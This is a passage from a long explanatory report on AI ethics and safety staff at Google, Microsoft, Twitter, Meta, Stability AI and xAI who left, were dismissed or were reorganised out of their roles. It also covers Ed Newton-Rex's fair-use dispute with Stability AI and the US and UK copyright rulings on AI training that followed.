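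Dylan Baker had joined Google in 2017 through a one-year, lower-paid programme for new graduates. In the letter, Baker wrote of being "one of many people leaving Google with ethical concerns in mind" and complained that the company mostly rewarded work that engaged only superficially with such concerns. Baker's main criticism was that Google's leaders no longer saw any reason to let staff influence the company's direction when that might slow its growth.

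Hanna and Dylan Baker both joined the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after Google removed her. In June 2021 she was still raising money for it and told Simonite that it would build on her work with the Ethical AI team and with Black in AI. She wanted researchers to have a choice beyond "Do I get paid by the DOD or by Google?" (the US Department of Defense). DAIR gave Hanna and Baker jobs doing similar research under the same manager, which few others who resigned in protest had. Having somewhere to go may also help explain why they left when they did, after being unhappy for more than a year.

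Some of those who stayed also did so on principle. An employee elsewhere in Google's research department told Ghaffary that they and their colleagues strongly disapproved of how Google had treated Gebru but felt a duty to remain. "It feels irresponsible for no one who cares about ethics to be here," the employee said. This argument depends on employees having some influence from the inside, which Hanna and Dylan Baker no longer believed was possible.

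### Marian Croak and the research review

On 18 February 2021, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google put its responsible-AI work under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president and one of its most senior Black executives. Dastin and Dave counted ten teams under her, studying subjects from racial bias in algorithms to technology for disabled people. VentureBeat noted that Google's announcement did not mention Gebru or Mitchell. The Ethical AI team had asked for structural change, but its members learned of the reorganisation from the press. Hanna complained that they were "the last people to know" inside the company. Croak told them there had been a miscommunication.

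At a staff meeting the next day, Croak asked employees to hold her "fully responsible" for turning the situation round. Several members of the team doubted that she had the power to do it, even if she meant well. By June the reorganisation was the only one of their demands that Google had met, according to Ghaffary. The company had not apologised to Gebru and Mitchell, offered them their jobs back or publicly committed to academic freedom.

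Dean also announced changes on 19 February, as Google closed its inquiry into Gebru's exit without disclosing its findings (Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021)). He wrote that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" (CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*). Google would revise how it handled such exits and consider progress on diversity when evaluating its vice presidents.

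Researchers cared most about how Google vetted their papers. Dave and Dastin, also writing for Reuters, had reported in December 2020 that the company had added a "sensitive topics" review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, reviewers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. One manager urged researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems like YouTube's to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

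In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, told hundreds of colleagues that Google's lawyers had required changes to his paper, which showed that language models can leak personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. The lawyers had "concerns" changed to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had references to Google's technology deleted. Google replied that it had no objection to the topic and that its lawyers had corrected inaccurate legal terms. Correcting legal terms might explain deleting a word like "breach", but not replacing "dangers" with "risks".

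Dean conceded that the review "is and was confusing" and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Google promised a questionnaire by mid-2021 to assess each project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. But in one memo, Dean gave lawyers a permanent role in sensitive research, and a Google source told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Hanna said the process was still "arbitrary" when she left, and that a paper's outcome depended heavily on who reviewed it. In June 2022 Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed anything (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022).

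### The promise to double the staff

In May 2021 Croak announced that the responsible-AI group would double in size, to 200 researchers, and that Pichai would raise its budget. Croak gave no deadline, but Mickle (2021) reported in *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* that this would happen "in the coming years". When Tech Brew asked about funding, a Google representative had no more details to share (*What on earth are they doing?*, 2021).

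A year after promising to double the group, Google still would not give a headcount, a budget or a timetable. Hanna told Tech Brew that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said that her teams were continuing to grow. Hanna had left in February 2022, nine months after the promise, and had seen the group from one of its smaller teams. But Google could have settled the matter by publishing its headcount. There is no public evidence that it had kept the promise by mid-2022, though no one could show that it had broken it, since the promise had no date.

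The baseline was uncertain as well. Doubling to 200 implies that Croak had about 100 researchers in May 2021, but a month earlier a Google spokesman had told Bloomberg that "hundreds of people" worked on responsible AI. Both can be true if the larger figure included people outside Croak's group. In that case, Google could change her total by moving teams into or out of the group. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for the new organisation, told Tech Brew that the accessibility team had moved to another part of the company.

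### Whether the team collapsed

The New Republic published an account of the team's implosion, and Simonite wrote that Google had "fully decapitated" it. Simonite's description is more accurate. Dave and Dastin reported that the team had 12 people in December 2020, and Ghaffary counted ten in June 2021. The difference matches the two dismissals, so there is no sign of any other net loss in those six months, although some members told reporters they were looking for work. Hanna and Dylan Baker left in early 2022. If nobody else joined or left, eight people remained, and the team had lost a third of its members in 14 months, two by dismissal and two by choice.

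The Ethical AI team lost its direction after Gebru and Mitchell were dismissed, and Google had not replaced either of them by June 2021. Researchers took turns running the weekly meeting, asked their former managers for advice, and chose two members to keep the rest of Google informed about the team's work. Newer members did not always know whom to ask about basic things, such as where to find their salary. "It still feels like we're in a holding pattern," Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that spring.

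The team's later publications are harder to establish. Google answered questions about its commitment by pointing to more than 200 publications on responsible AI in a year, but that figure covered all its responsible-AI staff, so it doesn't show what ten people without a manager produced. Dean had cited a similar figure in December 2020, before the team lost Mitchell. Hanna said in June 2021 that individual researchers were trying to continue their work. The Waymo study resumed after an interruption, but Waymo kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish it. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper appeared in 2021 without Google's name on it. Google had ordered Mitchell's name off the paper, and she was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" (Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*).

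The team's influence on products probably suffered more than its output. Part of Mitchell's job had been to keep other teams up to date with the research, and she told Ghaffary that after the dismissals, "the people threading that needle are gone". Dylan Baker said that Google seemed not to want the research to lead to concrete changes in its products.

Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in Croak's organisation, was more hopeful and thought Google was "heading in the right direction". But he said product teams did not have to seek an ethics review, so his colleagues had to persuade them that ethics would make a product better. When that failed, the teams went ahead anyway. He said YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews, because they heard from customers when something went wrong.

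## Responsible-AI teams cut at Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and Google, 2022–2024

Between September 2022 and January 2024, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta and Google broke up five teams whose job was to study or prevent harm from the companies' own technology. They laid off some staff and moved most of the rest to other departments. After Google dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team, two members resigned and published their reasons. No similar resignations are documented from these five teams, although two people left for unknown reasons.

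| Team | When the company broke it up | Size beforehand | What happened to the staff | Safety-motivated resignations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | Most due for new roles, with no guarantee for the rest | None documented |
| Microsoft: Ethics and Society | October 2022 and March 2023 | About 30 in 2020 | Most transferred, the last seven or so laid off | None documented |
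| Twitter: Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | November 2022 | Not known | All but one laid off | None documented (the last member quit, reason unknown) |
| Meta: Responsible AI | November 2023 | Not known | All transferred, most of them to generative AI | None documented |
| Google: Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | Not known | 90 per cent transferred to trust and safety | None documented (the leader left, reason unknown) |

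### Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team was part of its AI organisation and included engineers, designers and philosophers. It helped product designers apply the company's principles, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote. A former member told the newsletter Platformer that designers would read the principles and say "I don't know how this applies". Platformer first reported the team's layoff in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do while they could still change it.

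The team peaked at about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision at a meeting, audio of which Platformer obtained. He said that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that Microsoft's negative effects on society were significant and had always worried the team. Montgomery refused, but he assured the staff that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear.

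On 6 March 2023, about five months later, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

Microsoft replied that its investment in responsible AI was still growing, and that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. That may well be true, but the six-year period began before Microsoft had built up most of its responsible-AI staff, so the number could have fallen since 2020 and still be higher than it was at the start. Microsoft's statement gave no figures. Platformer counted three groups at the company that were still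 working on AI risks.

For the team's last big project, in 2022, its researchers wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from text. They had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They also thought that few artists had probably agreed to the use of their work as training data. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name.

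Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October, the same month it cut the team. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. The researchers could warn the people running the product but had no power to require a particular fix.

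One employee told Platformer that eliminating the team had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk". Such objections are well documented at Microsoft, but resignations over safety are not. Some of Platformer's sources were former employees, but the article doesn't establish whether any had resigned.

### Twitter

Twitter's team was known by its initials, META, but had no connection with Facebook's owner. Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director, led its research into whether Twitter's algorithms treated people fairly. She had also launched a bounty inviting outsiders to find bias in one of the company's algorithms, which Gizmodo called the first of its kind.

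The staff expected trouble when Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter, and they hurried to publish. Three weeks before the takeover, they released a paper on bias in moderation through an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. According to Business Insider, which drew on interviews in Wired, several more papers on misinformation and algorithms followed at about the time Musk took charge. One former member said the aim was to "stick a flag in the ground" before the sale closed, and publishing early did protect some of the work from the new owner.

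About a week after Musk took over, Twitter laid off everyone on the team except one person. Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email, with the words "Happy layoff eve!" Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, including Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager. The team's exact size is not known.

Thousands of people lost their jobs in the company-wide layoffs that followed within days, so Musk may simply have been cutting costs. Chowdhury offered another explanation in an interview quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), where she was by then a fellow, saying that people mistook ethics work for "some like, woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. Her theory would explain why Twitter removed nearly the whole team, but a company in a hurry to save money might also have found it easy to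 cut researchers who did not run any part of the service. Fortune (2023) wrote that AI ethics teams were among the first that technology companies cut as they turned to efficiency that year.

The only member who kept their job quit later in November. Business Insider gave no reason, but plausible ones include an objection to Musk's plans, a better offer, and the impossibility of doing a whole team's job alone.

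### Meta

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Meta (then Facebook), set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 and explained in a 2021 blog post why she was optimistic about it. In September 2022 Meta disbanded the team, whose roughly two dozen members included engineers and ethics experts. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta would give most of them other roles, without guaranteeing everyone a job. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's objectives.

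Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the generative AI product group, which Meta had formed that February, and the rest moved to its AI infrastructure division. Verdict, citing The Information, said the change was meant to put more resources into generative AI. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, said the members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI.

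Carvill's assurance is hard to check, because an engineer who tested systems for bias in October 2023 would count as reassigned whether they spent November doing the same work under a new manager or improving a chatbot full time. There is no documented safety-motivated resignation in response to either of Meta's decisions, but reassigned staff could easily have left some months later without anyone outside noticing.

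By 2026 Meta was recruiting safety specialists again. In June it hired the team behind Virtue AI, a start-up that sold automated red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses) and tools that block harmful behaviour in running systems. Virtue AI's customers and partners had included Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. An internal memo announcing the hires called safety "foundational" work for a company shipping AI to billions of people.

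According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, two of the three founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to work under Nat Friedman at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's most advanced models. The third, Sanmi Koyejo, was to work under the head of Meta's FAIR research lab.

On 2 October 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta had let go of the founders and other members of the start-up's team about four months after hiring them. These exits are dismissals because Meta ended the arrangement. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed different working styles and said that the labs remained committed to safety, alignment and addressing the risks of the most advanced models. "Different working styles" could mean a clash of personalities or a disagreement about how much testing a model needs before release.

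AI researcher Andrew Tulloch's departure from Meta that autumn was voluntary but had no reported connection with safety. He delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of open-source models and AI assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Someone leaving in protest at a company's models would be unlikely to wait for their successful launch.

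### Google

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the AI Principles that the company adopted after the Maven protests. In January 2024 its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and Google moved 90 per cent of the team to the trust and safety group in its global affairs division. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that employees doubted whether the company could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. Gennai's reasons for leaving are not known, so her departure cannot be counted as safety-motivated. There is no documented resignation by anyone she had managed.

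Google reorganised again that April, announcing in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in its research division, which had once included the Ethical AI team, would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility staff had recently joined the central trust and safety team, where Google said it was investing more in testing.

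In August 2026, news broke that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which also handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, also raised the concern that the team would lose access.

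The two moves are hard to justify by the same principle. If responsibility staff work better close to the models, as Google argued in 2024, moving 90 of them away should make their work worse. Google could answer that researchers need to be near the models, while people who write and apply policy do not. But the staff's fears were about identifying risks in new models, and closeness should matter for that work.

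### The argument for embedding

Microsoft and Google both defended moving responsibility staff closer to the people who build products. Montgomery made the case most directly when he told Microsoft's Ethics and Society team that more of its energy would go into "the individual product teams that are building the services and the software", while the central hub gave up some of its responsibilities. Meta similarly offered reassurance that its former Responsible AI staff would keep supporting such work. Twitter had no equivalent argument, since it laid off nearly everyone on its team.

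There is a good case for embedding ethics specialists with engineers. They hear about features early in development, know how the model works, and can suggest changes before a launch date is announced. A central team of seven or even 30 people cannot follow every product at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Michael Bennett, the responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that there was "definitely some logic" to moving Meta's ethics staff closer to its engineers. He also raised the possibility that Meta wanted the team to contribute more to revenue.

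The main objection to embedding specialists in product teams is that they usually report to someone whose main job is to ship the product. They may also have no colleague nearby who shares their concerns, and nobody has the job of comparing products across the company. Outsiders also find it harder to tell whether the work continues, because there is no longer a separate team to track.

### What interview studies found

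*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how responsible-AI work goes in practice. It draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours spent at talks and workshops. One of the four researchers worked at Google, and the paper disguises the names of interviewees and their companies. It does not compare embedded staff with central teams, so its evidence can be used to test the companies' reasoning but not to determine which arrangement works better.

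Several findings support embedding ethics specialists in product teams. Interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage but ran into trouble when a team consulted them just before launch. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at a large company, thought early involvement would remove most of the anger that late objections caused. Some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the specialists, even though the product teams understood the model better. A central ethics team can make it easier for product teams to do this.

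Other interviewees had more success when they talked like product staff. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". This works well when a fairer product is also a better one, but it is much less useful when the right answer is to abandon a feature. Several interviewees described cases where the solution was not to use AI at all.

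Ali and colleagues also found three obstacles that embedding would leave in place or make worse. First, product managers controlled time and money. Teams were friendly to ethics staff but told them "we have to get to launch". Moving a specialist into the product team puts that person under the same deadline, and possibly under the manager who set it.

Performance targets were the second. Staff earned promotion by improving measures such as revenue or monthly users. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, was told early on that everything would change if a chief executive made ethics one of the company's main targets. James, an intern at a company that depended on users' attention, had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw anyone find such proof. Embedded staff would probably face these targets in their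 own appraisals too.

Finally, frequent reorganisation broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. Microsoft's Ethics and Society staff went through two reorganisations in five months, counting the team's dissolution.

The researchers called their interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because the interviewees had to win people over one at a time, without the power to require anything. The researchers explained this as "decoupling", a term from organisational studies for when a company's formal policy has little connection to its everyday practice, or the practice has little effect on results. A company can publish principles and hire sincere people to uphold them while its products stay much the same.

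Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, wanted leaders to require reviews early in development and let ethics staff mandate changes before a launch. That authority probably matters more than where ethics staff sit in the company. An embedded specialist who could stop a launch would have more influence than a central team that could only write memos, as Microsoft's researchers did about Bing Image Creator. In the remarks Platformer published, Montgomery promised the product teams more energy and responsibility, but he did not promise the transferred staff a veto.

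An interview with Siva, a director outside the ethics teams at a large technology company, illustrates what can happen when each team is responsible for its own ethics. He had never consulted the company's fairness team. He said it was "not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products", and that each team had its own standards. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

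*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with AI ethics staff at eight companies, found that contractors and volunteers shaped the work as much as full-time staff did, because ethics teams were new and small. Headcounts of central teams therefore understate how many people were doing the work, which supports the companies' argument that the work could continue without those teams. But volunteers have other jobs, and their managers evaluate them on those jobs.

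Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf had earlier studied "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics inside Silicon Valley companies. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), companies needed such people to bring ethical frameworks into teams that span divisions. A company that embeds a specialist in each product team can still lose this work across divisions unless somebody connects the specialists.

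The studies support the companies' claim that ethics staff do better when they join a project early. They do not support the larger claim that scattered staff accomplish more than a central team, because the main problem in most interviews was that staff lacked authority, and transferring them does not give them any.

### Why so few resigned

How the companies made these cuts helps explain the lack of resignations. People who have just lost their jobs cannot resign, and people who have been transferred still have a salary and perhaps some hope of continuing their work. Microsoft moved most of the staff to other jobs in October, then eliminated the team, by then about seven people, in March. Members of Google's Ethical AI team, by contrast, kept their jobs and their team after losing their managers, so they still had positions to resign from.

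Dave, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He said he left because he realised that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with "really no protections in place for me". He thought companies were putting unreasonable pressure on people who were often too junior to decide whether to cancel a product.

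Dave's exit is a borderline case. He left mainly because of stress and personal risk, but he faced that risk because he expected to find harm his employer might not want to hear about. His employer is not publicly known, so his account cannot be matched to any of the teams above. Other interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru.

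There may be more people like him. The researchers contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Four who agreed to talk would not let the researchers record them.

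## Stability AI: Ed Newton-Rex's resignation over training data

Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team at Stability AI, announced his resignation on 15 November 2023. The company had told the US Copyright Office that AI developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and he disagreed. A year earlier, Microsoft's Ethics and Society researchers had raised similar concerns about artists in a memo on Bing Image Creator, but no resignation over that memo is documented.

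### How a model learns from existing works

Ben Brooks, then Stability's head of public policy, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the developers of Stable Diffusion had trained it on two billion captioned images (Brooks, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*). They filtered these from LAION-5B, a European non-profit's open dataset of links to images on the public web.

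To train this type of model, called a latent diffusion model, software compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and adds random noise to them. The model uses the picture's caption to help estimate the noise, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to make the next estimate slightly better. Over an enormous number of repetitions with many pictures, the parameters come to link the word "dog" with fur, for example. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Stable Audio, Stability's music generator, works similarly, with recordings in place of pictures.

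Developers have to copy each picture or song to train a model on it, even though the finished model is not a collection of those works. Copying is one of the rights that copyright law reserves for the owner.

### Fair use and the test of market harm

Fair use is an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains that judges weigh four factors:

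- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the potential market for the original

No single factor decides a case, though judges often focus on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. Fair use has previously protected new technologies that cannot work without copying, including home video recorders and search engines.

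Generative AI makes the market test hard to apply. A model trained on the catalogue of a composer who sells background music for advertisements might reproduce one of her tracks, so customers no longer need to buy it. It might instead produce thousands of cheap new tracks that copy none of hers but still take her customers, which lawyers call market dilution. Whatever the model produces, its developer has avoided paying her for the training data. Judges agree that reproducing her track counts as harm, but they disagree about dilution and the unpaid fee.

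### The resignation

Newton-Rex had worked on AI-generated music for 13 years and was a published choral composer. He founded Jukedeck, an early AI music company, and sold it in 2019 to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. After jobs at TikTok and a music app, he joined Stability in 2022. His team launched Stable Audio in September 2023. MusicRadar reported that Stability trained it on 19,500 hours of music from AudioSparx, a production music library, under an agreement between the two companies. AudioSparx received a share of the revenue in return.

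The U.S. Copyright Office's notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (August 2023) invited comments on how copyright law should treat AI. On the first page of its 23-page reply, Stability called AI development "an acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" that fair use protects. Newton-Rex quoted that sentence in his resignation letter and wrote that he "wasn't able to change the prevailing opinion on fair use at the company".

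The evidence for Newton-Rex's motive is very strong. He published his reasons when he left and named the document he objected to. He also told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that he wasn't sure what he would do next, which makes it less likely that he left for a better job (Smith (2023), in *Stability AI’s outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken*). He doesn't seem to have had a grudge either, since he thanked Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, and wrote that the company took a more nuanced view than some of its competitors.

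Stability did not change its position. It thanked Newton-Rex for his contribution, and Mostaque replied on X by posting the company's submission. According to the BBC's *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*, he said the firm believed fair use "supports creative development".

### His argument

Newton-Rex began with a legal argument. One of the four factors in deciding fair use is the effect on the market for the original work, and he argued that generative models "can clearly be used to create works that compete" with the works they are trained on. He therefore could not see how this kind of training could be fair use.

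Newton-Rex's premise about competition is hard to deny, at least for music and illustration. His conclusion that the training is not fair use needs more support, because a judge may find that a use harms the market and still rule it fair if the other factors weigh heavily enough. He also had to assume that competition from new works counts as harm. A songwriter who grew up listening to Motown competes with its catalogue but owes Motown nothing if the new songs don't copy the old ones.

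He then put the law aside, since fair use was not designed with generative AI in mind, and argued that it was morally wrong for companies worth billions of dollars to use creators' work without permission to make products that could replace those creators, in a society where creators rely on copyright for their living. He told the BBC that many people make music or art for no money, hoping that the copyright will one day be worth something. He wanted companies to get creators' consent first, and was open to them paying through revenue shares, upfront fees or equity.

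The moral argument does not depend on how the courts rule, and it is a better answer to the Motown comparison. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'*, write that copyright law lets people learn freely from each other's work because human learning has limits, and no one can memorise thousands of artists' work and instantly produce variations on it. They propose a new legal right over AI training, which suggests they doubt existing law protects creators well enough, whereas Newton-Rex thought the existing market test already favoured creators.

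### Stability's answer

Stability's main reply was that training is a form of learning. In extracts from its submission printed in PetaPixel's *Here’s Why AI Companies Think They Can Use Photographers’ Work Without Compensation* (2023), the company wrote that "models learn behaviors, they do not store works". It argued that a model finds patterns across billions of examples, without depending on any single picture or song or stitching old works together. This matters legally because copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not ideas, facts or styles themselves. Stability added that Japan, Singapore, the European Union and several other jurisdictions had already changed their laws to accommodate AI training.

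The claim about storage is too strong. Brooks himself told the senators that repeated images in the training data raise the risk that a determined user could get the model to produce "a lookalike work". A paper by Nicholas Carlini at Google had also shown that language models can leak copyrighted text. Newton-Rex's complaint, however, was that the model's new works compete with the works it was trained on. He never said that the model stored anything, so showing that it didn't would not answer him.

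Brooks came closer to answering him when he called AI "a tool, not a substitute for creators" and pointed out that smartphones had not destroyed photography. He offered no sales figures to support this prediction. He quoted three designers and an architect who used Stable Diffusion to work faster, but illustrators or composers of stock music, who were more likely to lose customers, would have been a harder test of his claim.

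Brooks also said that Stability had collected more than 160 million opt-out requests from creators and would honour them when it trained new versions of Stable Diffusion. This is a concession, but an opt-out still lets the company use a photograph until the photographer finds out and objects, whereas Newton-Rex's principle requires it to ask first.

Like Stability, OpenAI, Google and Meta told the Copyright Office that they should not have to pay for copyrighted training data, and Newton-Rex said his criticism applied to every company that took this position. He was sure that others inside these companies agreed with him and hoped they would speak up, but his letter named nobody.

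### What the Copyright Office and the courts have said

None of the rulings since 2023 was about Newton-Rex, and there is no sign that his resignation influenced them. Authors, publishers and record companies would have argued market harm anyway. Malone and Pasquale had counted 87 US copyright suits against AI companies by March 2026.

The U.S. Copyright Office gave its view in a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. Non-commercial research that does not reproduce the works is likely to be fair, while copying pirated works to make competing content is unlikely to be. The office partly supported Newton-Rex's position by treating competition as a reason against fair use, but it rejected neither side outright.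 It also thought government intervention would be premature.

Judges in California split a month later. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, and compared it to a person reading books and remembering their themes and style. He found that the market factor favoured Anthropic because the training had not produced infringing substitutes, Mondaq reported. If he is right, Newton-Rex's argument fails even though its premise is true, because competition from new works that copy nothing is not a harm copyright law prevents. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion, but to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate websites.

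Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about its Llama models. His reasoning was much closer to Newton-Rex's. He warned that market dilution could defeat a fair use defence and wrote that companies would generally need to pay. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued brought no meaningful evidence of dilution. Chhabria also rejected their claim that Meta had cost them licensing income.

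In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view on licensing income. It ruled that ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, had no right to train its search tool on summaries written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges counted harm to Westlaw and to a potential market for training data. The objection to counting unpaid fees is that it assumes the copying was unfair, since an owner is only entitled to a fee if it was. The court also said that ROSS's tool differed from generative AI because it only returned existing passages, so companies that make chatbots and music generators can argue that the ruling does not apply to them.

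A music case may test Newton-Rex's argument more directly. Universal Music Group and two other publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their song lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, their lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for "synthetic" lyrics in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the publishers could not point to any specific harm. The publishers' figure does not show how many of the people asking would otherwise have paid for a human songwriter's work.

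Judge Eumi Lee questioned whether Claude's lyrics threatened the publishers' market. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Atkins 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She did not rule at the October 21 hearing. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked a New York court to decide the same question for news articles. The US Justice Department has told that court that training language models can be fair use.

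The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability in Britain over Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures but said it had done so outside the country, and Getty dropped its claim over that copying at trial (Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*), so the High Court never decided whether the training was lawful. In November 2025 the court rejected Getty's separate claim that the model was an infringing copy, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal a year later.

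### The licensed alternative

Newton-Rex's case is easier to judge than the Google resignations because he objected to a single published policy and made a legal claim that courts can accept or reject. No court could have settled the question at Google of whether detecting objects in drone footage was too close to killing people. Newton-Rex had also already built the kind of product he was asking for, Stable Audio, which is a counterexample to the claim that companies cannot make good products without unlicensed data. Stability had made that claim itself. Brooks had told the Senate it was "doubtful" that recent advances would be possible without free learning from existing works.

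The 19,500 hours are only a partial counterexample because they came from one library through one agreement, while the two billion images used for Stable Diffusion had a vast number of owners. In a submission quoted by PetaPixel, one AI company warned that developers would have to find "millions and millions" of rights holders to pay each a tiny royalty. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* adds that this would be daunting for the richest companies and impossible for small ones. Newton-Rex accepted that there was no "silver bullet". Malone and Pasquale suggest a clearing house like ASCAP, which collects fees from radio stations and venues and passes them on to songwriters. That would reduce the cost of finding rights holders but not the cost of paying them.

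After leaving Stability, Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that get permission for their training data, and organised a statement by creators against unlicensed training. Unlike an open letter, certification gives companies a commercial reason to ask for consent. It also requires someone to decide what counts as consent, which is becoming harder.

Suno, a start-up whose software generates songs, had defended training on scraped music as fair use. In 2026 it released new models trained partly on music licensed from Warner Music Group and BMG, and withdrew its older ones. Sony Music and Universal sued anyway, according to Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Suno had also trained the new models on its users' songs and preferences, and the labels say this material came from older models built on recordings Suno had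 copied without permission. Suno says the claims are wrong on the facts and the law.

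## xAI: departures of founders and safety staff

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, and all eleven had left by the end of March 2026. Hardly anyone who left the company stated any objection. One co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, connected his exit with AI safety but did not criticise the company. At least three safety staff also left around the end of 2025 and gave no reasons. There is a good deal of evidence that xAI neglected safety, but much less that its founders left for that reason.

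### The eleven co-founders

Reports put xAI's founding team at twelve people including Musk, or eleven without him. The February 2026 headlines that half the team had left were based on the count of twelve. By then, six of the eleven founders other than Musk, who controlled the company, had left.

| Co-founder | Left | Reason given | Known next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | 2024 | Not known | OpenAI |
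| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Not known | AI start-ups |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | To support AI safety research and start-ups | His own investment firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Ill health | Informal adviser to xAI |
| Tony Wu | About 10 February 2026 | None | Not known |
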